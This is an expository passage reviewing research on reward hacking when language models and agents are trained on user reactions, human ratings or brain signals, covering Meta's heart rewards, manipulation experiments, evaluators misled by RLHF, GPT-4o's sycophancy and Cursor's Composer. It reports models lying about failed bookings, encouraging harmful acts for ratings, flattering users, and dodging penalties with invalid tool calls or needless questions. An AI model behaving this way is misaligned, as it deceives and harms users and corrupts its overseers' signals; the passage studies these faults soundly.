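In theory, random noise in the labels changes only the constant in the lower bound, which then depends on the amount of noise. Aouad and colleagues prove that the upper bound and the lower bound's dependence on $M$ and $K$ stay the same when labels are drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The difference in the constant also disappears as the budgets grow. In the construction where developers compare every pair, each answer then takes part in more comparisons, so its share of wins becomes a reliable measure of its quality.

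To test this, the team drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. For the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation. For the smaller proxy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The experiment is therefore consistent with an unchanged form, but could not have detected a small change.

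A change in the constant can still matter a lot in practice. In experiments by Dubois and colleagues, policies trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons judged by people, no better than the 44% before training, while consistent GPT-4 labels raised the figure to 50%. Noise also determined whether a fall was visible. This is consistent with the 2026 law, which describes how the peak's height depends on the amount of data. Noisier labels make a worse proxy, and its peak can come early enough for an experiment to reach it.

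The theorem assumes that noise is independent across comparisons and that the chance of error depends only on the difference in true reward. If annotators share a bias, such as a preference for padding, the true reward need not grow with $\log M$.

### Setting the KL budget

The law implies that the KL budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves available reward unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats, and twice as many allow about 0.7. For best-of-n, where the divergence is close to $\log n-1$, the number of draws can therefore grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

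The value of $p$ is unknown for real prompts, so a developer can't use the rule to set the first budget. They would have to find the peak for one dataset, using trustworthy judgements of the answers, and could then use the rule to adjust the budget as the dataset grows. The dataset would also have to grow roughly as it did in the experiment, which added new prompts with 300 comparisons each. Adding comparisons for the same prompts might help less.

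Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, so applying their results to reinforcement learning needs extra care. In the 2022 measurements, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. A budget in nats that suits best-of-n could therefore stop reinforcement learning long before its peak.

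## Training on users' reactions

A gold reward model applies the same scoring function throughout an experiment, whatever the policy writes, but flattery and false claims can change how people react. Companies nevertheless train chatbots on their users' reactions, which cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for. In 2025, a team at Meta described how it had done this with heart reactions.

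### From hearts to a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts are more common in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. People also often leave one as they end a conversation.

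The team chose hearts partly because they were correlated with loyalty. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but someone who already likes a product may both leave hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't imply that answers written to collect hearts would make people return.

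To build a decoder, the team collected a million answers, 100,000 of them with a heart. Hearts are normally much rarer, at about one per 1,000 messages. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model read up to ten turns of each conversation and learned to estimate the probability that the answer would get a heart. On later conversations, it scored answers with a heart above answers without one 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users tend to react poorly to refusals.

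The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Two other reward models scored its helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The team added the predicted hearts at a weight of 0 (baseline), 0.1 (moderate) or 0.3 (aggressive). At each step, the policy wrote four answers to a prompt, and the algorithm trained it on the best-scoring one. A single round of best-of-4 moves a policy by only 0.6 nats, but training ran for about 10,000 steps. A KL penalty limited the total drift.

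### What the live test measured

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions and counted hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
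| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person can send many.

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, the difference in points is more informative than these percentages. If the scores are on the model's original scale, the aggressive version's deficit of 0.25 points means that its typical answer would win about 44% of comparisons with a typical baseline answer. For the moderate version, the figure would be 48%.

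The answers hardly changed in length, but they became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The aggressive version also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the chatbot replied with a farewell each time.

People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart in the training data. The reward model learned this association, so training made farewells more common. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

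This looks like the causal kind of Goodhart effect. Contented users who are about to leave may both send a heart and exchange goodbyes, in which case a farewell that interrupts a conversation would not make a heart more likely. Even if every added "bye" had still doubled the chance of a heart, the extra farewells would have raised the total by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

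### Three faults in a reaction-based reward

A reward based on reactions can be wrong in three ways. Put everything on one scale and let $V(y)$ be the true reward of an answer $y$, here the user's own interest. Let $S(y)$ be the average reaction that people actually give, and $R(y)$ the decoder's prediction of it. Finally, let $S_0(y)$ be the reaction they would give if they knew all the relevant facts and the policy had not worked on their mood or opinions. Then

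$$R(y)-V(y)=\underbrace{R(y)-S(y)}_{\text{misprediction}}+\underbrace{S(y)-S_0(y)}_{\text{influence}}+\underbrace{S_0(y)-V(y)}_{\text{misstatement}}.$$

Suppose that a chatbot tries to book a flight and fails.

| Fault | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misprediction: the decoder mispredicts the signal | The decoder predicts a heart for a long apology, but the apology annoys people | Real reactions differ from predicted ones |
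| Influence: the policy changes the person's reaction | The chatbot claims that it has booked the flight, and the person believes it and leaves a heart | The reaction changes when the person learns the facts |
| Misstatement: the signal misstates the person's interest | The person knows that there is no booking but leaves a heart for the friendly tone | Informed reactions differ from a separate measure of what the person needed |

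More training data can reduce misprediction, but it doesn't reduce influence or misstatement. A decoder that predicts reactions more accurately may even lead the policy to exploit them sooner.

In Meta's test, the rise in real hearts is evidence against misprediction as the main fault. The decoder's average predicted probability rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the confidence intervals of the live result. Its average scores had also correlated at 0.95 with the heart rates of ten earlier model versions. The decoder may still have mispredicted the farewells, because the test could not detect a possible contribution as small as 2%.

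The evidence for misstatement is stronger. Helpfulness scores fell as hearts rose, and Han and colleagues concluded that the heart predictor was probably useful only for tone and style. However, the helpfulness score imitates expert annotators, who the study argues don't represent ordinary users, so some of the drop could reflect a difference in taste. The study also records the model saying goodbye to a user who had just said hello, which is harder to explain that way.

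Meta's measure could also mislead because it counted hearts per message, which can rise without users giving more hearts. If people leave one heart at the end of each conversation and the chatbot ends conversations after eight messages instead of ten, hearts per message rise by 25%. Counting hearts per conversation would avoid this error.

The model may also be influencing users' reactions. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone might make people give hearts more readily, or might be exactly what they wanted. Counting hearts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

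### Simulated users who could be misled

Earlier experiments deliberately made it possible for the model to influence users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their algorithm learns from individual answers marked good or bad, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. They repeatedly collected conversations with the latest policy and trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones. Because the reward came directly from the ratings, without a decoder, misprediction could not occur.

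In the first of four settings, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it high ratings when it supported them. The policy learned to encourage them. In the second, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the policy learned to claim success or to cast doubt on the trip.

In the third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated later messages more highly, so the policy learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the policy learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings, although the model had already been through safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well in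 three of them.

Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who did. Even when only 2% did, the policy learned to encourage drug use among them while giving everyone else proper advice. The other users' ratings prevent this only if the policy can't identify the 2%. Suppose a harmful answer earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, and a proper answer earns the reverse. A policy that can't tell the groups apart does best by giving everyone the proper answer, for an average of 0.96. A policy that recognises the 2% from what they write about themselves can average 1 by giving only them the harmful answer.

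The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected little of the harm, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models, up to Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters.

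These experiments show that a simple algorithm will find and use a weakness in people's ratings if one exists. They don't measure how common such weaknesses are in real people, and Williams and colleagues describe the third setting as unrealistic.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people, though these were paid evaluators rather than users. They distinguish three rewards: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and the proxy used in training. Misprediction is the difference between the proxy and approval, and the difference between approval and correctness includes the other two faults.

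In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

For the reading task, the team trained one policy on a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and another on a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. The coding model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests, to imitate the students, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. For each task, people then judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written them.

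| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The figures for wrong answers come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't simply reflect a harder set of questions. The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540), so they had not grown careless either. After training, the reading model's false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The coding model wrote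 tangled programs that were hard to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests.

In the terms used for decoders with fixed error rates, training raised $\beta$, the chance that a bad answer passes as good. For the general reward model, about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, so Youden's index $J$ is roughly one minus twice the error rate. $J$ fell from about 0.18 to about 0.04, so after training people's approval contained almost no information about correctness.

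In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later gave a different explanation for the reading results. They found that the original study's code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

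They then repeated the experiment for the general reward model with full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or other details of the set-up.

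Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two experiments. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a less severe fault. The measurements of human judgement still show that people approved more wrong answers after training. But they no longer support the claim that ordinary training on human preferences usually has this effect, because in most cases here the policy could not find the right answer and the proxy could not recognise it. Wen and colleagues' own comparison also supports this conclusion. When they trained on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

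### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

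The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also lists fresher data and changes to how the model used memory among the possible causes, and it has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

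Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. Misprediction can't explain this approval, because it came from real users. One measure in such trials is the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had used as a reward, so a trial could easily repeat the fault it was meant to detect. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

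Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices were popular but showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using these signals from users for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

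After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to offer some new models to volunteers first. Commercial pressure continued to favour answers that people enjoy. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's executives were worried that a safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

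### Cases from 2026

OpenAI has since traced another odd habit to a reward, though this reward did not come from users' reactions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

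The reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data and built new tools for auditing model behaviour. Like Meta's "bye", the goblins were harmless in any one answer, and a reward had slightly favoured them. But goblins are easy to count once someone looks for them, and users had already complained about the model's manner, whereas flattery had earned approval in trials.

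The coding company Cursor trains on reactions much faster than Meta did. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that turns users' responses to Cursor's coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours, which is close to live decoding. In a live comparison, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

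Composer also exploited two gaps in the way the system turned reactions into rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. The system discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 20% chance of success. Attempting it earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

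The other gap was that Composer lost reward for bad edits but not for code it never wrote, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward never discouraged asking more, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward.

In both exploits, the policy avoided situations in which users' reactions could count against it, without needing to please or mislead anyone, so the faults lay in what the system recorded and scored. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder, because people trying to get work done notice when a model fails them. That protection only works when users can see the failure. A programmer can see that the assistant has stopped editing, but the simulated customers in the booking experiment could not see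 that their flight had never been booked.

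## Training on brain signals and facial expressions

A decoder of brain responses or facial expressions can in principle read a person's reaction to every action they watch, without the person having to press a heart or a thumbs-up. Researchers have used these reactions to train robots, game-playing agents and a language model. In most of these experiments, however, nobody watched the policy as it learned. It trained on recordings of people reacting to something else, which limits the decoder errors it could exploit.

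### From an error response to a robot's reward

In their 2025 study of a simulated robot arm, Kim and colleagues added the brain reward $0.5-p$, where $p$ is the decoded probability that an observer saw an error, to the ordinary task reward with a weight $w$:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + w\,(0.5-p).$$

If the decoder assigns a 90% probability to an error, the arm loses $0.4w$, and if it assigns 10%, the arm gains $0.4w$. The brain reward provides a number at every step, whereas the task reward covers only success and collisions, which leaves an arm that never reaches the goal with little to learn from.

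The seven-joint arm had to carry an object past obstacles to a goal. The brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people watching a robot. For each person, the team trained a decoder on the recordings of the other 11.

| Weight of brain reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
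| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Success was highest at a weight of 0.3 and lowest at 0.5, but the spreads are very large. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the largest possible spread for a success rate averaging 0.22 is about 0.41, so a spread of 0.38 means that most results were close to complete success or complete failure. It would take about 60 independent runs at each weight for the rise from 0.22 to 0.37 to reach two standard errors, and about 150 for the fall from 0.22 to 0.14. Kim and colleagues do not state how many runs the averages cover. They did test the weight of 0.3 in five runs with each of the 12 decoders, and the arm learned faster with nearly all of them than it did without the brain reward.

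They attribute the decline to large weights amplifying the noise in the decoded signal and pushing the arm towards cautious corrections instead of progress. The low number of collisions at a weight of 0.5 fits this explanation, but at 0.4 the arm collided more often than with no brain reward.

Excess caution could also be a form of reward hacking. An observer sees no error when the arm barely moves, so each idle step could earn up to $0.5w$. If the policy were exploiting the decoder, the brain reward would rise during training while success fell. Kim and colleagues did not report the brain reward separately, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

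However, the way they used the recordings makes exploitation unlikely. They fed the EEG segments to the decoder in sequence and describe no rule for matching a segment to the arm's latest movement. Without such a rule, $p$ is unrelated to what the arm just did, so the brain reward is random noise around a constant, and the policy can gain from it only by changing the length of an episode. If a rule did supply an error recording after each wrong movement, the arm would have received useful feedback but still could not have discovered a movement that observers misjudge.

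The arm learned faster even when the decoders were only moderately accurate. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but one would also expect this result if the benefit did not depend on the content of the brain signals. A control experiment with shuffled recordings would show whether that content mattered.

### Adding noise on purpose

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used near-infrared recordings from 21 people who had watched or remotely controlled a robot arm. When people only watched, about half of the arm's actions were deliberately poor. Each stored example contained the situation, the action, the task reward and the brain signal the action had evoked. A new policy learned to pick up and place a cube from these examples and from its own attempts.

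The team fed the decoder's output into different parts of the learning algorithm. Where the algorithm would normally have used a number $x$, they replaced it with

$$x'=\beta\,(x+c\,\mu_{\hat y}),$$

where $\hat y$ is the decoder's verdict on the action (such as "optimal"), $c$ is its confidence, $\mu_{\hat y}$ is a typical value of $x$ for actions with that verdict, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant.

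Changing the reward in this way made little or no difference. Changing the action-value estimates, which predict the long-run reward after each action, helped the most, and changing how often the algorithm revisited an example helped less. Santaniello and colleagues believe the action values worked best because they influence the policy most directly.

Their algorithm may also have played a part. It used *hindsight replay*, which treats the place where the cube ended up in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal, and recalculates the reward. If the brain signal changed the reward before this step, recalculating it would have erased the change in many examples.

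To check that the gains came from the brain data, Santaniello and colleagues randomly flipped the decoder's outputs. Flipping a two-class output with probability $\tau$ multiplies Youden's index $J$ by $1-2\tau$, so a flip rate of 0.25 halves the index and a rate of 0.5 reduces it to zero. The benefit of changing the action values shrank as the flip rate rose. The version that changed the reward had shown no benefit, and noise barely affected it. The researchers conclude that the brain signal itself produced the improvement.

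Another result complicates that conclusion. At a noise level of 0.5, where a two-class verdict is no better than chance, performance in the watching task fell only to the level of the three-class decoder, which still beat the baseline in most conditions. So part of the gain may have come from adding values to the estimates, regardless of the verdict.

The recordings also stopped helping once the policy reached a success rate of about 0.2. One possible reason is that a better policy had less to learn from the stored actions, half of which were poor. The recordings were also fixed, whereas live observers would have reacted to the policy's new behaviour.

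Every verdict in this experiment had the same chance of being flipped, whatever the robot had done, so the added errors were random noise.

### Games and faces

Real brain decoders make errors that depend on the agent's behaviour. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from people watching an agent move through a maze. Their decoder detected 77% of the mistakes in which the agent moved to a wrong cell, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed put. The five mistakes it detected best were all wrong moves.

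That difference is too small to make mistakes more rewarding than correct actions. The decoder misread about 25% of correct actions as errors, so a mistake would earn more reward only if the decoder detected it less than 25% of the time. When Xu and colleagues pooled the viewers, detection rates for individual mistakes averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 13 points, so such a mistake would lie almost four standard deviations below the average. For a single viewer, the standard deviation was about 28 points. Part of this larger spread must come from having few recordings of each mistake, but it suggests that a reward based on one person's brain signals would leave more mistakes largely undetected than a reward based on several people's.

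Xu and colleagues compared two ways of using the signal. One used the decoder at every step of training and penalised the agent whenever it found an error response. In the maze, this method needed about 2,070 responses per person. At one action every 1.5 seconds, a person would have to watch for 52 minutes to supply a single training run, and the learning curves average ten runs. No recording session reached 15 minutes, so the agent must have trained on reused recordings.

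In the other method, people watched 10 or 20 games before training began, and the team fitted a reward model to the decoded responses. This method needed 76% fewer responses, and the agent learned 2.25 times as fast as without brain signals. The team also reduced the weight of the learned reward from 3 at the start of training to about 0.15 after 240 episodes. This made learning more stable, and it would have limited how much the policy could gain from the model's errors late in training.

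One reason to read brain signals instead of asking people is speed. Xu and colleagues had online workers press keys to mark each move in a similar maze as right or wrong. After the team removed inattentive workers, the rest caught only 53% of the errors when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and 22% when it moved every half second. The comparison with EEG is not quite fair, since the brain recordings came from different people in a laboratory.

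Facial expressions are easier to record than brain activity, but their meaning is less clear. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), 17 people watched a virtual taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care, but nobody told them their reactions would teach it. A neural network then learned to infer from their facial and head movements which of the three events had happened.

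Smiles were among the most common reactions, but they were not clearly linked to either good or bad events. Several earlier systems had treated a smile as approval, but a policy trained for smiles could learn to crash whenever crashes amused the viewer. Six of the researchers tried to rank the three events by value from the viewers' reactions alone, without knowing what each event meant, and only one did significantly better than chance.

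Cui and colleagues also tested live decoding with ten new viewers. Each viewer watched one episode while the taxi estimated from their face how they ranked the three events, and drove according to the most likely ranking. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi scored better than a random policy would have. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran this informal test at home with unpaid friends.

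People did watch the policy as it learned in these sessions, but the policy had little room to exploit them. Three events can be ranked in only six ways, so at worst a misread expression could make the taxi follow the wrong plan out of six. It could not lead the taxi to a new behaviour that happened to produce the right expression.

### Language and image models

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, trained a language model on preferences decoded from EEG. They used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time. Their decoder, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, received the text and 840 EEG values per word, and learned to score positive sentences above neutral and negative ones.

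| Decoder's input | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random numbers | 75.4% |

Most of the accuracy came from the text. The brain data added 3.6 points, but this gain looks twice as large in the comparison with random numbers, because the random numbers made the decoder worse.

Harada and Oseki then used direct preference optimisation to train GPT-2, an older language model, to write positive reviews. Its reviews were about as positive as those of models trained on explicit human ratings or on the text-only decoder's preferences, so it is hard to tell what the EEG contributed to the trained model. The decoder's training labels also came from the sentiment of the sentences rather than from what readers liked, and a reader may recognise that a review is glowing but still think it badly written.

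The training included no brain responses to sentences that GPT-2 had written. Like other models trained by direct methods, GPT-2 could drift towards text outside its training pairs, but it received no feedback on which new sentences would evoke a misleading brain response.

In Zhang and colleagues' image system, people reacted to newly generated images. The share of images that users found satisfactory rose for all seven image generators, from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL and from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator. However, the study compared the final images only with the first ones. After each rejection, another model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, which might have improved the result regardless of the EEG signals. A version that rewrote the prompt a random number of times would have separated the effect of the EEG feedback from that of the rewriting. Because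 the system involves no training, the generator could not learn to make images that the decoder misreads.

### What recordings conceal

Matching recordings to actions by type can remove exactly the errors that a policy would exploit. Suppose viewers almost always notice when a robot arm hits something, but rarely notice when it drifts slowly off course. A decoder sets $p=1$ when it finds an error response and $p=0$ otherwise, and the reward is $0.5-p$. The decoder finds an error response after 95% of collisions, 5% of slow drifts and 10% of correct movements.

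With live viewers, each kind of movement gets its own average reward. Researchers could instead label each movement right or wrong and pair it with a random recording that has the same label. If half of the error recordings were recorded after collisions and half after drifts, the decoder would find an error response after 50% of wrong movements of either kind.

| Movement | Average reward with live viewers | Average reward with recordings |
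|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Collision | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The arm learns to drift with live viewers, because drifting earns slightly more reward than moving correctly, but it learns to move correctly with recordings. Random selection spreads the viewers' blind spot evenly over all mistakes, which turns a systematic error into random noise. Flipping verdicts at random, at a rate below 50%, would bring the rewards in each column closer together without changing their order.

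The studies with agents and language models differ in how they connected signals to behaviour.

| Study | Did people watch the policy learn? | Connection between signal and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No | Recordings in sequence, with no matching rule described |
| Santaniello and colleagues | No | Each recording stays with the old action that evoked it |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Recorded responses to an agent's moves |
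| Cui and colleagues | Yes, for one episode each | Live reactions |
| Harada and Oseki | No | Recordings of people reading a fixed set of sentences |
| Zhang and colleagues | No training took place | Live reactions to new images |

None of these experiments could have shown a policy finding a brain decoder's systematic errors over long training. That would require live viewers, a policy free to try new behaviour, and a measure of true reward that does not depend on the decoder. It would also require many hours of watching. At the gesture-controlled arm's rate of five judgements a minute, 10,000 judgements would take 33 hours.

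### Images optimised against models of the brain

Neuroscientists have come closer to testing this, though with images instead of policies. They train an artificial neural network to predict how neurons respond to an image, search for images that the network predicts will have an extreme effect, and show those images to a real animal. The search optimises against a learned model, and the animal's response shows whether the model's prediction was right.

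Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this with neurons in monkey V4, a middle stage of the visual system. Their images pushed the activity of chosen groups of neurons above naturally occurring levels. They also gained considerable control over whole populations of recorded neurons, although they say the method is not yet perfect.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) compared predicted and measured responses in more detail. They studied the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system, in three monkeys. On the first day, they recorded responses to natural images at about ten sites. Overnight, they fitted a network to these responses and used it to design small changes to new images. The next day, they measured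 the same sites' responses to the original and altered versions of the new images.

The aim was to change the whole group's activity in a chosen way, for example by raising activity at one site and leaving the others unchanged. In one experiment, a site that fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original images averaged 514 for the altered ones, although the changes to the images were almost invisible.

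The network was better at predicting which directions would be easiest to achieve than how large the effects would be. Its predictions for different directions ranged from about 4 to 10 standard deviations of a site's normal response, but the typical measured effect was 2.7. The network also underestimated the side effects. The researchers allowed at most 0.5 standard deviations of unwanted change, but the measured change for single images was about 1.1.

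The optimizer's curse would produce the same pattern, since the search picked images for their high predicted effect. The network may also predict less accurately for altered images than for the natural ones it was fitted to. The two causes are hard to separate without measuring altered images that were not selected for a high prediction. Either way, the images changed brain activity in the intended direction, but the effects were generally smaller than the network predicted.

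Gaziv and colleagues also used their network to look for a single change that would work on any image, but the network predicted that it would have no net effect. Each change had to fit its image. A policy exploiting a similar weakness would have to learn a different trick for each situation.

The method also works in people. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images optimised using a model of brain activity measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow. The images evoked consistent responses across subjects, so an effect found with a model of some people's brains may also occur in others.

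Whether an optimised image affects the viewer depends on the network used to design it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked people what they saw in slightly altered images. They designed some of the changes with ordinary image-recognition networks and others with *robust* networks, which developers train to resist small, deliberately misleading changes. The changes designed with ordinary networks made those networks misclassify the images but hardly affected what people reported. According to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, equally small changes designed with robust networks strongly disrupted people's perception and could steer it towards a chosen category.

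This experiment measured what people reported, not their brain activity, but it separates two of the faults a reaction-based reward can have. An ordinary network makes mistakes that people do not share, so optimising against it leads to misprediction, where the network's output changes but the person's reaction does not. Optimising against a robust network, whose mistakes are more like a person's, leads to influence, because the image changes what the person sees. A policy trained by live decoding could increase its reward only through changes that affect people.

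These studies optimised images to change visual responses, whereas a reward decoder reads a judgement such as satisfaction or the detection of an error. The monkey studies also recorded from electrodes inside the brain, which give a far more precise signal than EEG. The studies show that optimising against a learned model can find stimuli with unusual effects on a real brain, but not that a policy could use such effects to produce signals of approval in a person's brain.

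### The dispute over neural feedback

AE Studio, a technology consultancy that began working on brain–computer interfaces in 2021, has proposed *reinforcement learning from neural feedback*, in which brain signals would provide the reward for training AI systems. The aim is to capture human intentions more accurately, since brain activity may contain information that people do not express in words or choices. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a system trained only on human behaviour may imitate it through shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar situations, and that training on brain data might help by showing how people arrive at the behaviour.

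One critic objected that the proposal invites *wireheading*, in which a system gets its reward by acting on the source of the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. Here that source would be a person's brain. The critic argued that people should judge safety research by how badly it could turn out as well as by its possible benefits.

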